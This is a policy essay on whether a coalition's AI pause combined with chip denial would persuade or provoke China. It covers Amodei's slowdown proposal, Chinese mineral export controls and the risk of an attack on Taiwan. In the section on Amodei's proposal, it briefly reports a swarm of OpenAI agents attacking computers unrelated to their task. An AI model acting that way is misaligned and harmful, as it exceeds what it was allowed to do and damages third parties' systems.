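If everyone stopped developing AI on the same day, American developers would still have the best models and far more chips. A halt combined with chip denial would therefore preserve their lead, and Beijing could see it as a plan to keep China second. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently behind, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

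Slowing down might also reduce the United States' lead less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. They save effort by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States could regulate its own developers first and seek an international deal afterwards, partly because slowing American developers would slow China too.

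These are good arguments for persuading Washington that it can safely slow down, but they weaken the signal to Beijing. A Chinese official who accepted them could conclude that the slowdown was a way to hold China back while giving up little. However, ChinaTalk considered limits on compute and delayed releases. A complete halt lasting years would be a stronger signal, because it would put more of the American lead at risk if Chinese laboratories kept working.

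The losses would also last longer for China than for the coalition. An American developer that stopped a training run would keep the partly trained model, the staff and the data centre, and could restart within a day. If the coalition lifted its chip controls after three years, Chinese developers would not get back the computing they had missed, and they would have to order chips, wait for the fabs to make them and build data centres. Beijing would therefore accept a lasting loss in exchange for a promise that the coalition could break overnight. The coalition could narrow this gap by putting some of its own chips under foreign seal or dismantling them, much as the Soviet Union destroyed missiles.

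Even an expensive halt might not convince Chinese leaders that the coalition feared AI if they thought the fear far-fetched. According to Chan's *China is scared of AI*, neither Chinese politicians nor the founders of Chinese AI companies usually describe AI as an existential threat. Chinese companies are working on systems that improve their successors, but because they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, they believe a runaway acceleration is still far off. Policymakers seem to agree. Officials who think the danger is remote would look for another explanation for a rival's halt, and an obvious one is that the rival wants to lock in its lead.

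That attitude may be changing. Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, especially in cybersecurity. The research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the previous year.

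The New Indian Express describes a formal model from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, both states would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will carry on, which is the problem Kydd studied. In another, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The newspaper's columnist reports that this outcome ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, rather than when it runs short of chips. Losing chips may matter too, because it would widen the capability gap, which is one of the model's inputs. Still, a coalition that itself paused and published the evidence that had frightened it might change Beijing's view of the danger, which chip denial alone is unlikely to do.

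### Amodei's proposal in September 2026

No coalition has yet halted its own AI development, so nobody knows how Beijing would react. The nearest test began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

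He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The American government would have to exempt them from competition law so that they could negotiate.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, mainly China. The essay describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

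One of those levels is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. Amodei compared it to the American and Soviet agreements that capped nuclear missiles and thought it was barely achievable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

In the essay, Amodei also called for continued pressure on China. He wanted Washington to keep the best chips and chipmaking machines out of the country, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised training on model outputs (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

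Amodei also set a limit on the slowdown. Democracies could slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He expected coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This may have made the plan more acceptable in Washington, but it assured Beijing that the United States would not give up its lead, the one sacrifice that might have made the signal convincing. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out, which is the usual motive for preventive war.

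The replies from China came within two days. Global Times, in an editorial on 13 September, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The next day Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry, answering a question about the essay, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", a harsher response than it would give to the chip rule in November. Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as though it were White House policy.

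Researchers quoted by Global Times objected to the combination of terms. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said that Amodei admitted to needing China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The Korea Times reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV had also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. If officials share that suspicion, even an offer without chip restrictions would meet some distrust.

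On 14 September, President Trump attacked the slowdown from the American side, calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) refers to his remark that "whoever wins AI wins". Each government suspected that the plan would benefit the other, and each objected to the part that would hurt its own country. Trump's anger was some evidence that slowing down would be a real sacrifice for the United States, which should in principle have made the idea more credible in Beijing. But it also showed that the American government did not intend to make that sacrifice.

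This was a weak test of a self-binding pause. Amodei runs a company and could not bind the United States, let alone a coalition. Infobae noted that Anthropic had promised only to let others inspect it, and that any slowing depended on other people. China's replies are therefore little evidence of how it would respond if several governments stopped their own developers and let Chinese inspectors check. But they suggest that when a proposal combines restraint with chip restrictions, Beijing will focus on the restrictions. Leicht and Singer think China's rejection probably reflected the current rivalry, and that its position could change as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

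Amodei (2026) kept the same combination in a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed American legislation that would include speed limits, and said Anthropic had begun moving voluntarily towards such rules. He still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with outsiders

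Governments have successfully combined limits on themselves with trade restrictions on outsiders. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, and then reduce it. They had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members later, from the beginning of 1990. A 1990 amendment added a ban on exports to non-members from 1993.

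The trade measures were meant to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, and to make staying out unattractive. A non-member could escape them by showing that it kept to the same limits, which made it harder to argue that the real aim was to weaken its economy. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed to help developing countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. It is hard to say how much of this participation was due to the trade measures and how much to the money.

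CFCs were much easier to give up than frontier AI would be. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, could hope to sell them. Governments could check how many tonnes were produced and traded. Scientists had measured severe ozone loss over Antarctica by 1985, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast. Most importantly, a country that kept making CFCs would not gain military power over those that stopped, so the first countries to stop took little strategic risk.

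The protocol's members were phasing out the same chemicals that they refused to trade. A chip coalition that paused training would still deny China advanced chips while owning millions of its own, which it could use to run its existing models. To match the protocol more closely, the coalition would have to limit its own chips and exempt from the denial any outsider that could show it was keeping to the same limits.

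## China's mineral export controls as retaliation

China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces almost all of its gallium. Since 2023 it has limited exports of these and other minerals in response to American chip controls and tariffs. A coalition that cut off China's chip supply should expect mineral restrictions before other forms of retaliation, because Beijing already runs the export licensing system and has seen Washington make concessions under this pressure.

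### What China controls

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements. They are fairly common, but few deposits are rich enough to mine. Turning ore into pure metal and then into magnets takes specialised plants, most of them in China. Permanent magnets, used in electric motors and weapons, account for about 95 per cent of rare earth consumption by value. The strongest contain dysprosium or terbium. Yttrium protects turbine blades in jet engines and gas-fired power stations, and is also needed in some chipmaking equipment.

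Gallium, germanium and antimony are not rare earths. Gallium compounds are used in radio and power chips. AI processors are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would mainly affect the power and communications equipment around them. Still, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that AI data centres might need up to a tenth of today's world gallium supply by 2030.

The shares below are US Geological Survey and IEA figures reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *China's lead in critical minerals*.

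| Material | China's share of world output | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, primary | 99% (2025) | Radio and power chips |
| Germanium metal | Largest producer, share not given (2025) | Infrared optics, optical fibre, some chips |
| Antimony, mined | 36% (2025) | Flame retardants, ammunition |
| Natural graphite | About 80% (2025) | Batteries |
| Rare earths, mined | About 70% (2025) | Raw material for refining |
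| Rare earths, refined | 85% (2025) | Magnets, turbine coatings |
| Rare earth magnets, sintered | 94% (2024) | Motors, weapons |

China gives up very little money by withholding some of these materials. *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) cites customs data showing that Japan received 51 tonnes of yttrium oxide from China in September 2025. At the Chinese price of $9,144 a tonne, that shipment would be worth less than half a million dollars. A manufacturer that runs out may have to stop a production line worth far more. Withholding yttrium would hurt China far less than cutting off Europe's gas hurt Russia, which lost much of its best market.

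### From licences to the Busan truce

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first general American chip controls. It later added antimony and some graphite products, according to Acento's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026).

The day after the American chip rule of 2 December 2024, China's Commerce Ministry responded with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). The notice banned exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also banned, "in principle", sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, and tightened checks on graphite.

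The ministry also threatened legal action against people in any country who passed these Chinese materials on to American buyers. China had not previously claimed such broad power over re-exports, according to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*. Beijing condemns a similar American doctrine as long-arm jurisdiction.

China's next step was a response to President Trump's worldwide tariffs rather than to chip controls. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Jackson (2025) reported in *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* that carmakers ran short of these materials within weeks and paused production at some plants.

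China announced much wider rules on 9 October 2025, after Washington had introduced new export restrictions. The Chinese rules covered more rare earths, battery technology and industrial diamonds. A foreign company would have needed Chinese approval to export a product made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The IEA later estimated that full enforcement could put at risk about $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China.

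Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. G7 finance ministers agreed to coordinate their response and look for other suppliers. But Trump soon conceded that the tariff was "not sustainable", in an interview quoted in AFP's *China and US agree to fresh trade talks*.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, three weeks after China announced its rules. China paused the rules for a year and soon after suspended the general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States dropped the threatened tariff and suspended a rule that extended its export controls to the affiliates of restricted Chinese companies. China's April licensing requirements stayed in force, yet the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that rare earths would "flow freely as they did before April 4", according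 to Geo News' *China rare earths deal will 'hopefully' be done by Thanksgiving, says Bessent* (2025). The deal specified no quantities, so the two governments could easily disagree about whether China was keeping it.

### Effects on supply and prices

The December 2024 ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies rerouted shipments through third countries (Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025)). By August 2026 gallium cost about nine times as much in Europe and the United States as three years earlier, according to Nikkei figures reported by the South Korean site iNews24 (2026).

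A year after Busan, American imports of rare earths were still nearly 75 per cent below their level before the restrictions, according to calculations by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). Nikkei found a much smaller drop, with China's exports of the seven licensed rare earths to the United States in the first half of 2026 only 14 per cent below the first half of 2025. The baseline probably explains part of the gap, because the licences already applied for about half of Nikkei's comparison period.

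Exports of the seven to all countries fell by 16 per cent in Nikkei's comparison, so American buyers did no worse than average. China's total magnet exports, by contrast, reached a record in the first half of 2026 while sales to the United States stayed restricted (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). In August, China shipped 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States, 13 per cent less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). Since China was selling more magnets than ever, a lack of production is unlikely to explain the American shortage.

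Japan fared worst, with its supply of the seven rare earths falling by 51 per cent in the same comparison. It received no dysprosium or terbium after January 2026. In September it received four tonnes of yttrium oxide, down from 51 a year earlier. Kern also cites a European yttrium price of about $1.15 million a tonne, roughly 125 times the Chinese price. China had tightened its controls on Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan might intervene in a war over Taiwan.

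A coalition would need Japan to withhold the chipmaking equipment it supplies. Beijing could punish Japan more severely than the United States, which would give Tokyo a reason to leave the coalition or ask for exceptions. Tokyo has already asked Washington to press Beijing over its yttrium shortage.

### The position in December 2026

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. China's Commerce Ministry then extended its pause on the October 2025 rules to the same date (Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

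The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends on 27 January 2027. China's commerce ministry suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 in *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025). On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, in a notice that World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, identifies as No. 59 of 2026. These notices rule out the November 2027 end date given in Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*.

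| Chinese measure | What prompted it | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, later some graphite and antimony | Dispute over chip controls | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | American chip rule of 2 December 2024 | In force |
| General ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | American chip rule of 2 December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
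| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets | American tariffs of April 2025 | In force |
| Wide rules of October 2025 | New American export restrictions | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

While the general ban is suspended, officials no longer presume that they should refuse export licences, but exporters must still apply for them. The ministry can therefore reduce supply without an announcement by approving applications slowly.

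American officials think China has been doing something like this. In September they said China had carried out about two-thirds of what it promised on rare earths at Busan, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the South Korean agency Newspim. China denies breaking the deal. On 6 November Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, pressed Vice-Premier He Lifeng to carry out the deal in full (The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026)).

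Greer had earlier described some parts of the Chinese government as engaged and others as "quite bureaucratic", according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*. His remark recalls how American officials made the 1941 oil embargo total. A buyer whose licence is delayed can't easily tell whether the seller's leaders ordered it.

Washington released its November chip rule ten days after that call. China had threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of its mineral ban five days after the rule took effect. By late November it had announced no mineral restrictions in response, though it could have slowed licensing without an announcement.

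The truce remains fragile for other reasons. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. A Chinese spokesman asked for talks and reserved the right to take "necessary measures" (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Public comments on the chip rule close on 18 January, between the two Chinese deadlines, so each government could still adjust its policy in response to the other's.

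### Restraint or a spiral

Since 2023, China's threat to withhold minerals has both made Washington hesitate before adding chip controls and provoked it into adding more, with China retaliating against each new round.

For more than two years the dispute mostly escalated. The export licensing China introduced in 2023 did not stop the United States from tightening its chip rules that October or in December 2024. China went from requiring export licences for two metals to banning their sale to the United States, and then to claiming control over goods made abroad.

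In October 2025 the threats became serious enough that both governments backed down. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, said the mineral controls helped make Washington retreat. Bessent instead told the Financial Times, as relayed in Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ*, that the worldwide reaction had alarmed Chinese leaders. Both explanations could be true. But China did not get the existing chip controls lifted, and Trump still refused to sell it Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's best. The minerals gave China some protection against new restrictions, which is easier to get than the removal of old ones.

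After Busan, the two governments kept to their tacit bargain, in which China supplied minerals and the United States held back on technology controls. It is unclear how much of the American restraint was due to minerals, because Trump also wanted to sell chips and Nvidia lobbied for the sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent opponent of the controls, resigned the week before the November rule and returned a week after it. His absence may have made the rule easier to issue.

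The November rule showed that mineral leverage could not prevent every new control. Washington may have thought that China was already failing to keep its side of the bargain, or that closing loopholes did not break it. Beijing's response was much more restrained than in December 2024, when it imposed a ban within a day. It could have restored the ban by letting the suspension expire, as The Business Times pointed out before the Shenzhen summit. Instead it extended the suspension, but only for two months.

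Beijing had reasons to wait that were unrelated to chips, including $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts that the two governments had proposed but not finalised. The extension is therefore modest evidence that a wider trade relationship can withstand a new chip control. A coalition that wanted China to keep holding back would need to leave it with something to lose, such as tariff relief or access to less advanced chips.

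Complete chip denial would remove much of that incentive. Beijing would no longer hold minerals back to avert further chip restrictions, because the coalition would already have imposed them all. Beijing might then use the minerals to demand that the coalition lift the denial. The coalition could not agree without abandoning the pause, so this dispute would be much harder to settle than the one in October 2025.

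Mineral export controls could still help keep such a dispute below the use of force. They let Beijing impose large costs without ships, missiles or sabotage, and Beijing can lift them quickly. The ministry suspended the 2024 ban with a one-sentence notice. In 2025 the two countries came close to cutting off much of their trade, then pulled back without fighting.

China's ban on supplying the American military is more dangerous. Like chip denial, it is meant to weaken a rival's armed forces, and the Busan truce did not suspend it. If China tightened the ban, Washington could see this as preparation for war, especially during a crisis over Taiwan. That would add to the fears of decline that can make a preventive war seem worthwhile.

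### Why the leverage fades

High prices and unreliable supply encourage other countries to build their own refineries. China's share of rare earth refining fell from 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025 as plants opened in the United States and Malaysia. If its share kept falling at that rate, China would still refine half the world's rare earths in 2039. New investment could speed up the decline, though it will take longer for some materials than others.

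American officials have been much more optimistic than analysts about how soon the United States can stop depending on China's minerals. In October 2025 Bessent said that China's leverage would last 12 to 24 months at most. Twelve months have now passed, and he still complains about shipments. In September 2026 Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, predicted self-sufficiency in magnets within six to 18 months. Analysts generally expect a supply chain largely independent of China to take five to ten years, according to VOA's *US races to build rare earth supply chain as China tightens controls* (2026). Lynas, an Australian producer, does not plan to start making yttrium in Malaysia until 2028.

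Japan's experience supports the longer estimates. It has cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from 92 per cent in 2010 to below 60 per cent, but still suffered the worst shortages of 2026. Lower average dependence does little for a company that needs an element only China supplies in quantity.

New producers also fear that China will lower its prices and drive them out of business. To reduce that risk, the US government bought 15 per cent of MP Materials, an American rare earth company, for $400 million. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price and promised to buy the entire output of its second magnet plant for ten years. The government is building an emergency reserve of minerals such as gallium and cobalt too, but the target is only 60 days' supply.

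Once customers have paid to switch suppliers, many will stay with the new ones even if China relaxes its controls. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on the 2018–19 trade war showing that American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Companies that have spent that long testing products and arranging finance have little reason to return to Chinese suppliers.

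Each use of the leverage therefore helps to weaken it. Bessent thought China's threat was a mistake, and compared it to firing a gun in the air instead of leaving it on the table. Beijing could prolong its advantage by selling enough minerals to discourage new refineries abroad, but too little for customers to build large stocks. Its licensing in 2026 looks somewhat like this strategy, although slow processing by officials could produce the same result.

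A coalition enforcing a pause would have to stop China's chip industry from catching up. China would then face decades without advanced chips while its mineral export controls, its strongest economic weapon, lost their force, so it would have good reason to use them in the first few years. If its chip industry were catching up, waiting would suit Beijing because it would need the controls less as they weakened.

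## Whether chip denial makes an attack on Taiwan more likely

Attacking Taiwan would be far more dangerous for Beijing than withholding minerals, but it could cut off the coalition's supply of AI chips, most of which TSMC makes on the island. Many Taiwanese have hoped that the world's need for those chips would keep them safe. Chip denial cuts China off from the chips while the coalition still depends on them, so it could give Beijing a new reason to attack an island it already claims.

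### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from attack. The journalist Craig Addison proposed it in 2000, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularised it in 2021. Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, splits it into two claims. The first is that China holds back because it needs Taiwanese chips, and the second is that other countries, especially the United States, would defend Taiwan because they need them too.

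China's need for Taiwan's chips was a stronger reason for it not to attack in 2000, when its technology industry was young and TSMC was eager to expand there. Chip denial weakens that reason further, because China can't lose access to Taiwan's best chips by attacking if it already can't buy them. But China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan. Taiwan's chip output was worth $152.7 billion in 2025, and about a third of it was going to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Yoon, in *Taiwan has upped the ante in the cold war over chips*. The American rule of November 2026 still lets Chinese companies order many chips at 28 and 40 nanometres. If the coalition denied only the chips needed for frontier AI, China would still have some reason not to attack.

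*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) says the deterrent comes from companies further up the supply chain. TSMC depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, and China would lose access to all of them if it invaded. The paper argues that trade deters war when a country can't replace the goods, whatever their total value. Chip denial would use up this deterrent too. A coalition enforcing a pause would already be withholding even the older lithography machines and their spare parts, so it could not threaten to cut them off if China attacked.

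America would still need Taiwanese chips, and that need has been growing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan.

It is less clear that Americans would fight for chips. In *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, written for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, McCallion (2022) argues that a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that TSMC's investments in the United States could draw Americans into a war over interests that matter little to most of them. Both are arguing about what the United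 States should do, but officials in Beijing may also take such arguments as a sign that it would not fight.

The United States has reasons to defend Taiwan besides chips, including its alliance with Japan and its credibility in Asia. A self-binding pause would reduce America's need for new AI chips but leave those reasons in place.

### How denial could turn Taiwan into a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that America's dependence on Taiwan could invite an attack. Their premise is that the American lead in AI is narrow and largely due to better chips. Taiwan makes virtually all of those chips.

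China, by contrast, has lost access to many of them through export controls, so it would lose less if the fabs stopped. This was only partly true when they wrote and remains so. The US government later approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and Chinese companies have rented many more abroad. Complete chip denial would bring the claim much closer to the truth.

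If the United States depends on Taiwan's fabs and China doesn't, stopping them would slow American AI more than Chinese AI. China would only need to keep Americans from getting new chips while its own fabs kept running, which it could do without capturing or operating Taiwan's. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, so the immediate effect would be slower growth in American computing power.

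China's opportunity to exploit American dependence on Taiwan's chips would also shrink over time. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, and each one reduces the damage Beijing could do by stopping production in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. A Chinese government that wanted to use this leverage would therefore have a reason to act within a few years, much as a declining state does in theories of preventive war.

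They do not predict an attack. They expect politics to matter most to Beijing, and they cite China's weak economy, corruption in its armed forces and its troops' lack of combat experience as reasons for caution. They also think Chinese leaders may regard artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a range of tasks) as hype. But they worry that American progress, export controls and alarming language from Washington could change those leaders' minds. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives a similar warning about what Beijing might do if it believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan.

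### How much production has moved to Arizona

Taiwan makes about 60 per cent of the world's chips and more than 90 per cent of the most advanced, according to Foreign Ministry figures cited in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. In 2022, McCallion put TSMC's share of advanced chips at 92 per cent, based on a 2021 report, so the figure has hardly changed even though TSMC has since begun production in Arizona. The figure includes advanced chips for phones and laptops as well as for AI.

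TSMC's first fab in Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips and is now profitable. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company would start installing equipment in the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and in the third in September 2027, and that it was preparing the site for a fourth. The second fab should start mass-producing 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, according to ABC15's *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona*. Arizona will still be a generation behind Taiwan, where TSMC was mass-producing 2-nanometre chips by the end of 2025.

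TSMC has promised to spend $265 billion in the United States, enough for ten fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona, but has set no date for completing them (TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*). President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029. In 2024 the economist Kristy Hsu estimated that the Arizona fabs would meet less than 5 per cent of American demand. TSMC has since enlarged its plans, but it has one fab in production, so the share is probably still small.

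AI chips made in Arizona also depended on Taiwan in 2025, because they had to go there for advanced packaging before customers could use them. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build its first Arizona packaging plant, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. Until such plants open, an attack that stopped packaging in Taiwan could also hold up chips made in Arizona.

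These dates support the view that American dependence will last until about 2030. They also make the new Arizona fabs a weak reason for Beijing to hurry, because the fabs would not make much difference for several years. Chinese leaders would feel more pressure if they expected American developers to reach AGI before then.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan could also make Americans less willing to defend it. Taiwanese scholars disagree about how much this matters. Some told Domino Theory that TSMC's expansion abroad strengthens ties with countries that might help Taiwan, while others said the most advanced production will stay on the island.

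### Why Beijing might not attack over chips

China's Communist Party wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, written by the Council on Foreign Relations after the first American chip controls, argues that Taiwan's chips make an attack more damaging for China without changing Beijing's aim. It predicts that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that chips would neither cause nor prevent an invasion.

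The council's 2026 article adds that Chinese regulators have considered barring Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their chips made by foreign fabs, including TSMC. This is good evidence against the idea that China would invade to capture TSMC, since a government that wanted Taiwan for its fabs would be unlikely to prepare to do without them. McCallion also rejects the idea, because captured fabs would lose their foreign supplies. But the possible ban doesn't weaken Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, which is about stopping American access. If Chinese companies no longer used TSMC, China would lose even less by shutting it down.

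A better answer is that a war could badly hurt China. Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by The Western Journal. China would also risk sanctions, military defeat and nuclear war. If AI turned out to be an ordinary industry, delaying American AI by a few years would not be worth those risks.

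### What Chinese leaders would have to believe about AI

Chips would tip the decision only if Chinese leaders believed that the United States was close to an AI advantage that China could never overcome. They would also have to believe that American developers needed chips they did not yet have, and that an attack would delay those developers long enough to matter.

Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose that an attack would leave China 10 points worse off, counting everything except AI, and that a decisive American lead in AI would leave it 100 points worse off. The attack would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of that lead by more than 10 percentage points. If Beijing saw a 30 per cent chance of such a lead, a 50 per cent chance that the lead depended on new Taiwanese chips, and a 40 per cent chance that an attack would then prevent it, attacking would reduce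 the chance of the lead by only 6 percentage points, too little to be worthwhile.

The result would change if Beijing were already close to attacking for another reason. If a crisis over Taiwanese independence had reduced the net disadvantage of attacking from 10 points to 5, the same 6 points from chip denial would outweigh it. Chip denial is therefore more likely to contribute to a war when politics has already brought Beijing close to attacking than to cause one by itself.

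Beijing's caps on H200 purchases suggest that its leaders don't yet expect a decisive breakthrough in AI, but they might change their minds if a coalition announced a pause. If the coalition also stopped its own developers, and Beijing could verify this, Beijing would gain little by attacking Taiwan to prevent an American lead. If American developers carried on, Beijing would have a stronger motive to attack and very little of its own chip supply left to lose.

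### Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan is the member of any chip coalition most exposed to Chinese military force. For years it avoided direct confrontation with China over technology because China is its largest trading partner and Taipei feared economic or military retaliation.

In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 foreign entities, including Huawei and SMIC, to a list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply. Yoon called this a drastic departure from Taiwan's usual caution, but noted that it left existing contracts in place and that many Taiwanese companies have subsidiaries in mainland China, beyond Taipei's reach.

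Taiwan has been slower to restrict sales of AI hardware to China as a whole. Its leaders were uneasy about limiting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). In October 2026 Kung Ming-hsin, the economic affairs minister, said Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its control list and make unauthorised shipments to China a crime, but he gave no starting date. Until the rules take effect, prosecutors can charge smugglers only under other laws (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*).

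Kung linked the new controls to commitments in Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States. Washington is also pressing Taiwanese companies to build more fabs in the United States, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). Taipei is therefore under pressure to weaken both parts of the silicon shield, because selling less to China reduces what Beijing would lose by attacking, and moving production reduces what Washington would lose by staying out.

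Taiwan's role also makes chip denial look worse to Beijing. American intelligence agencies say China's threat of force is partly meant to counter what Beijing sees as "a U.S. attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise". If Washington used Taiwanese fabs to hold back Chinese AI, Chinese leaders could easily describe it in those terms, and they could resent it even if they did not believe in superintelligence.

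### American assessments of the risk

The best-known warning came in 2021 from Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, who told lawmakers that China could try to take Taiwan within six years. The period to 2027 became known as the Davidson window. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China aimed to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027 (Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026)).

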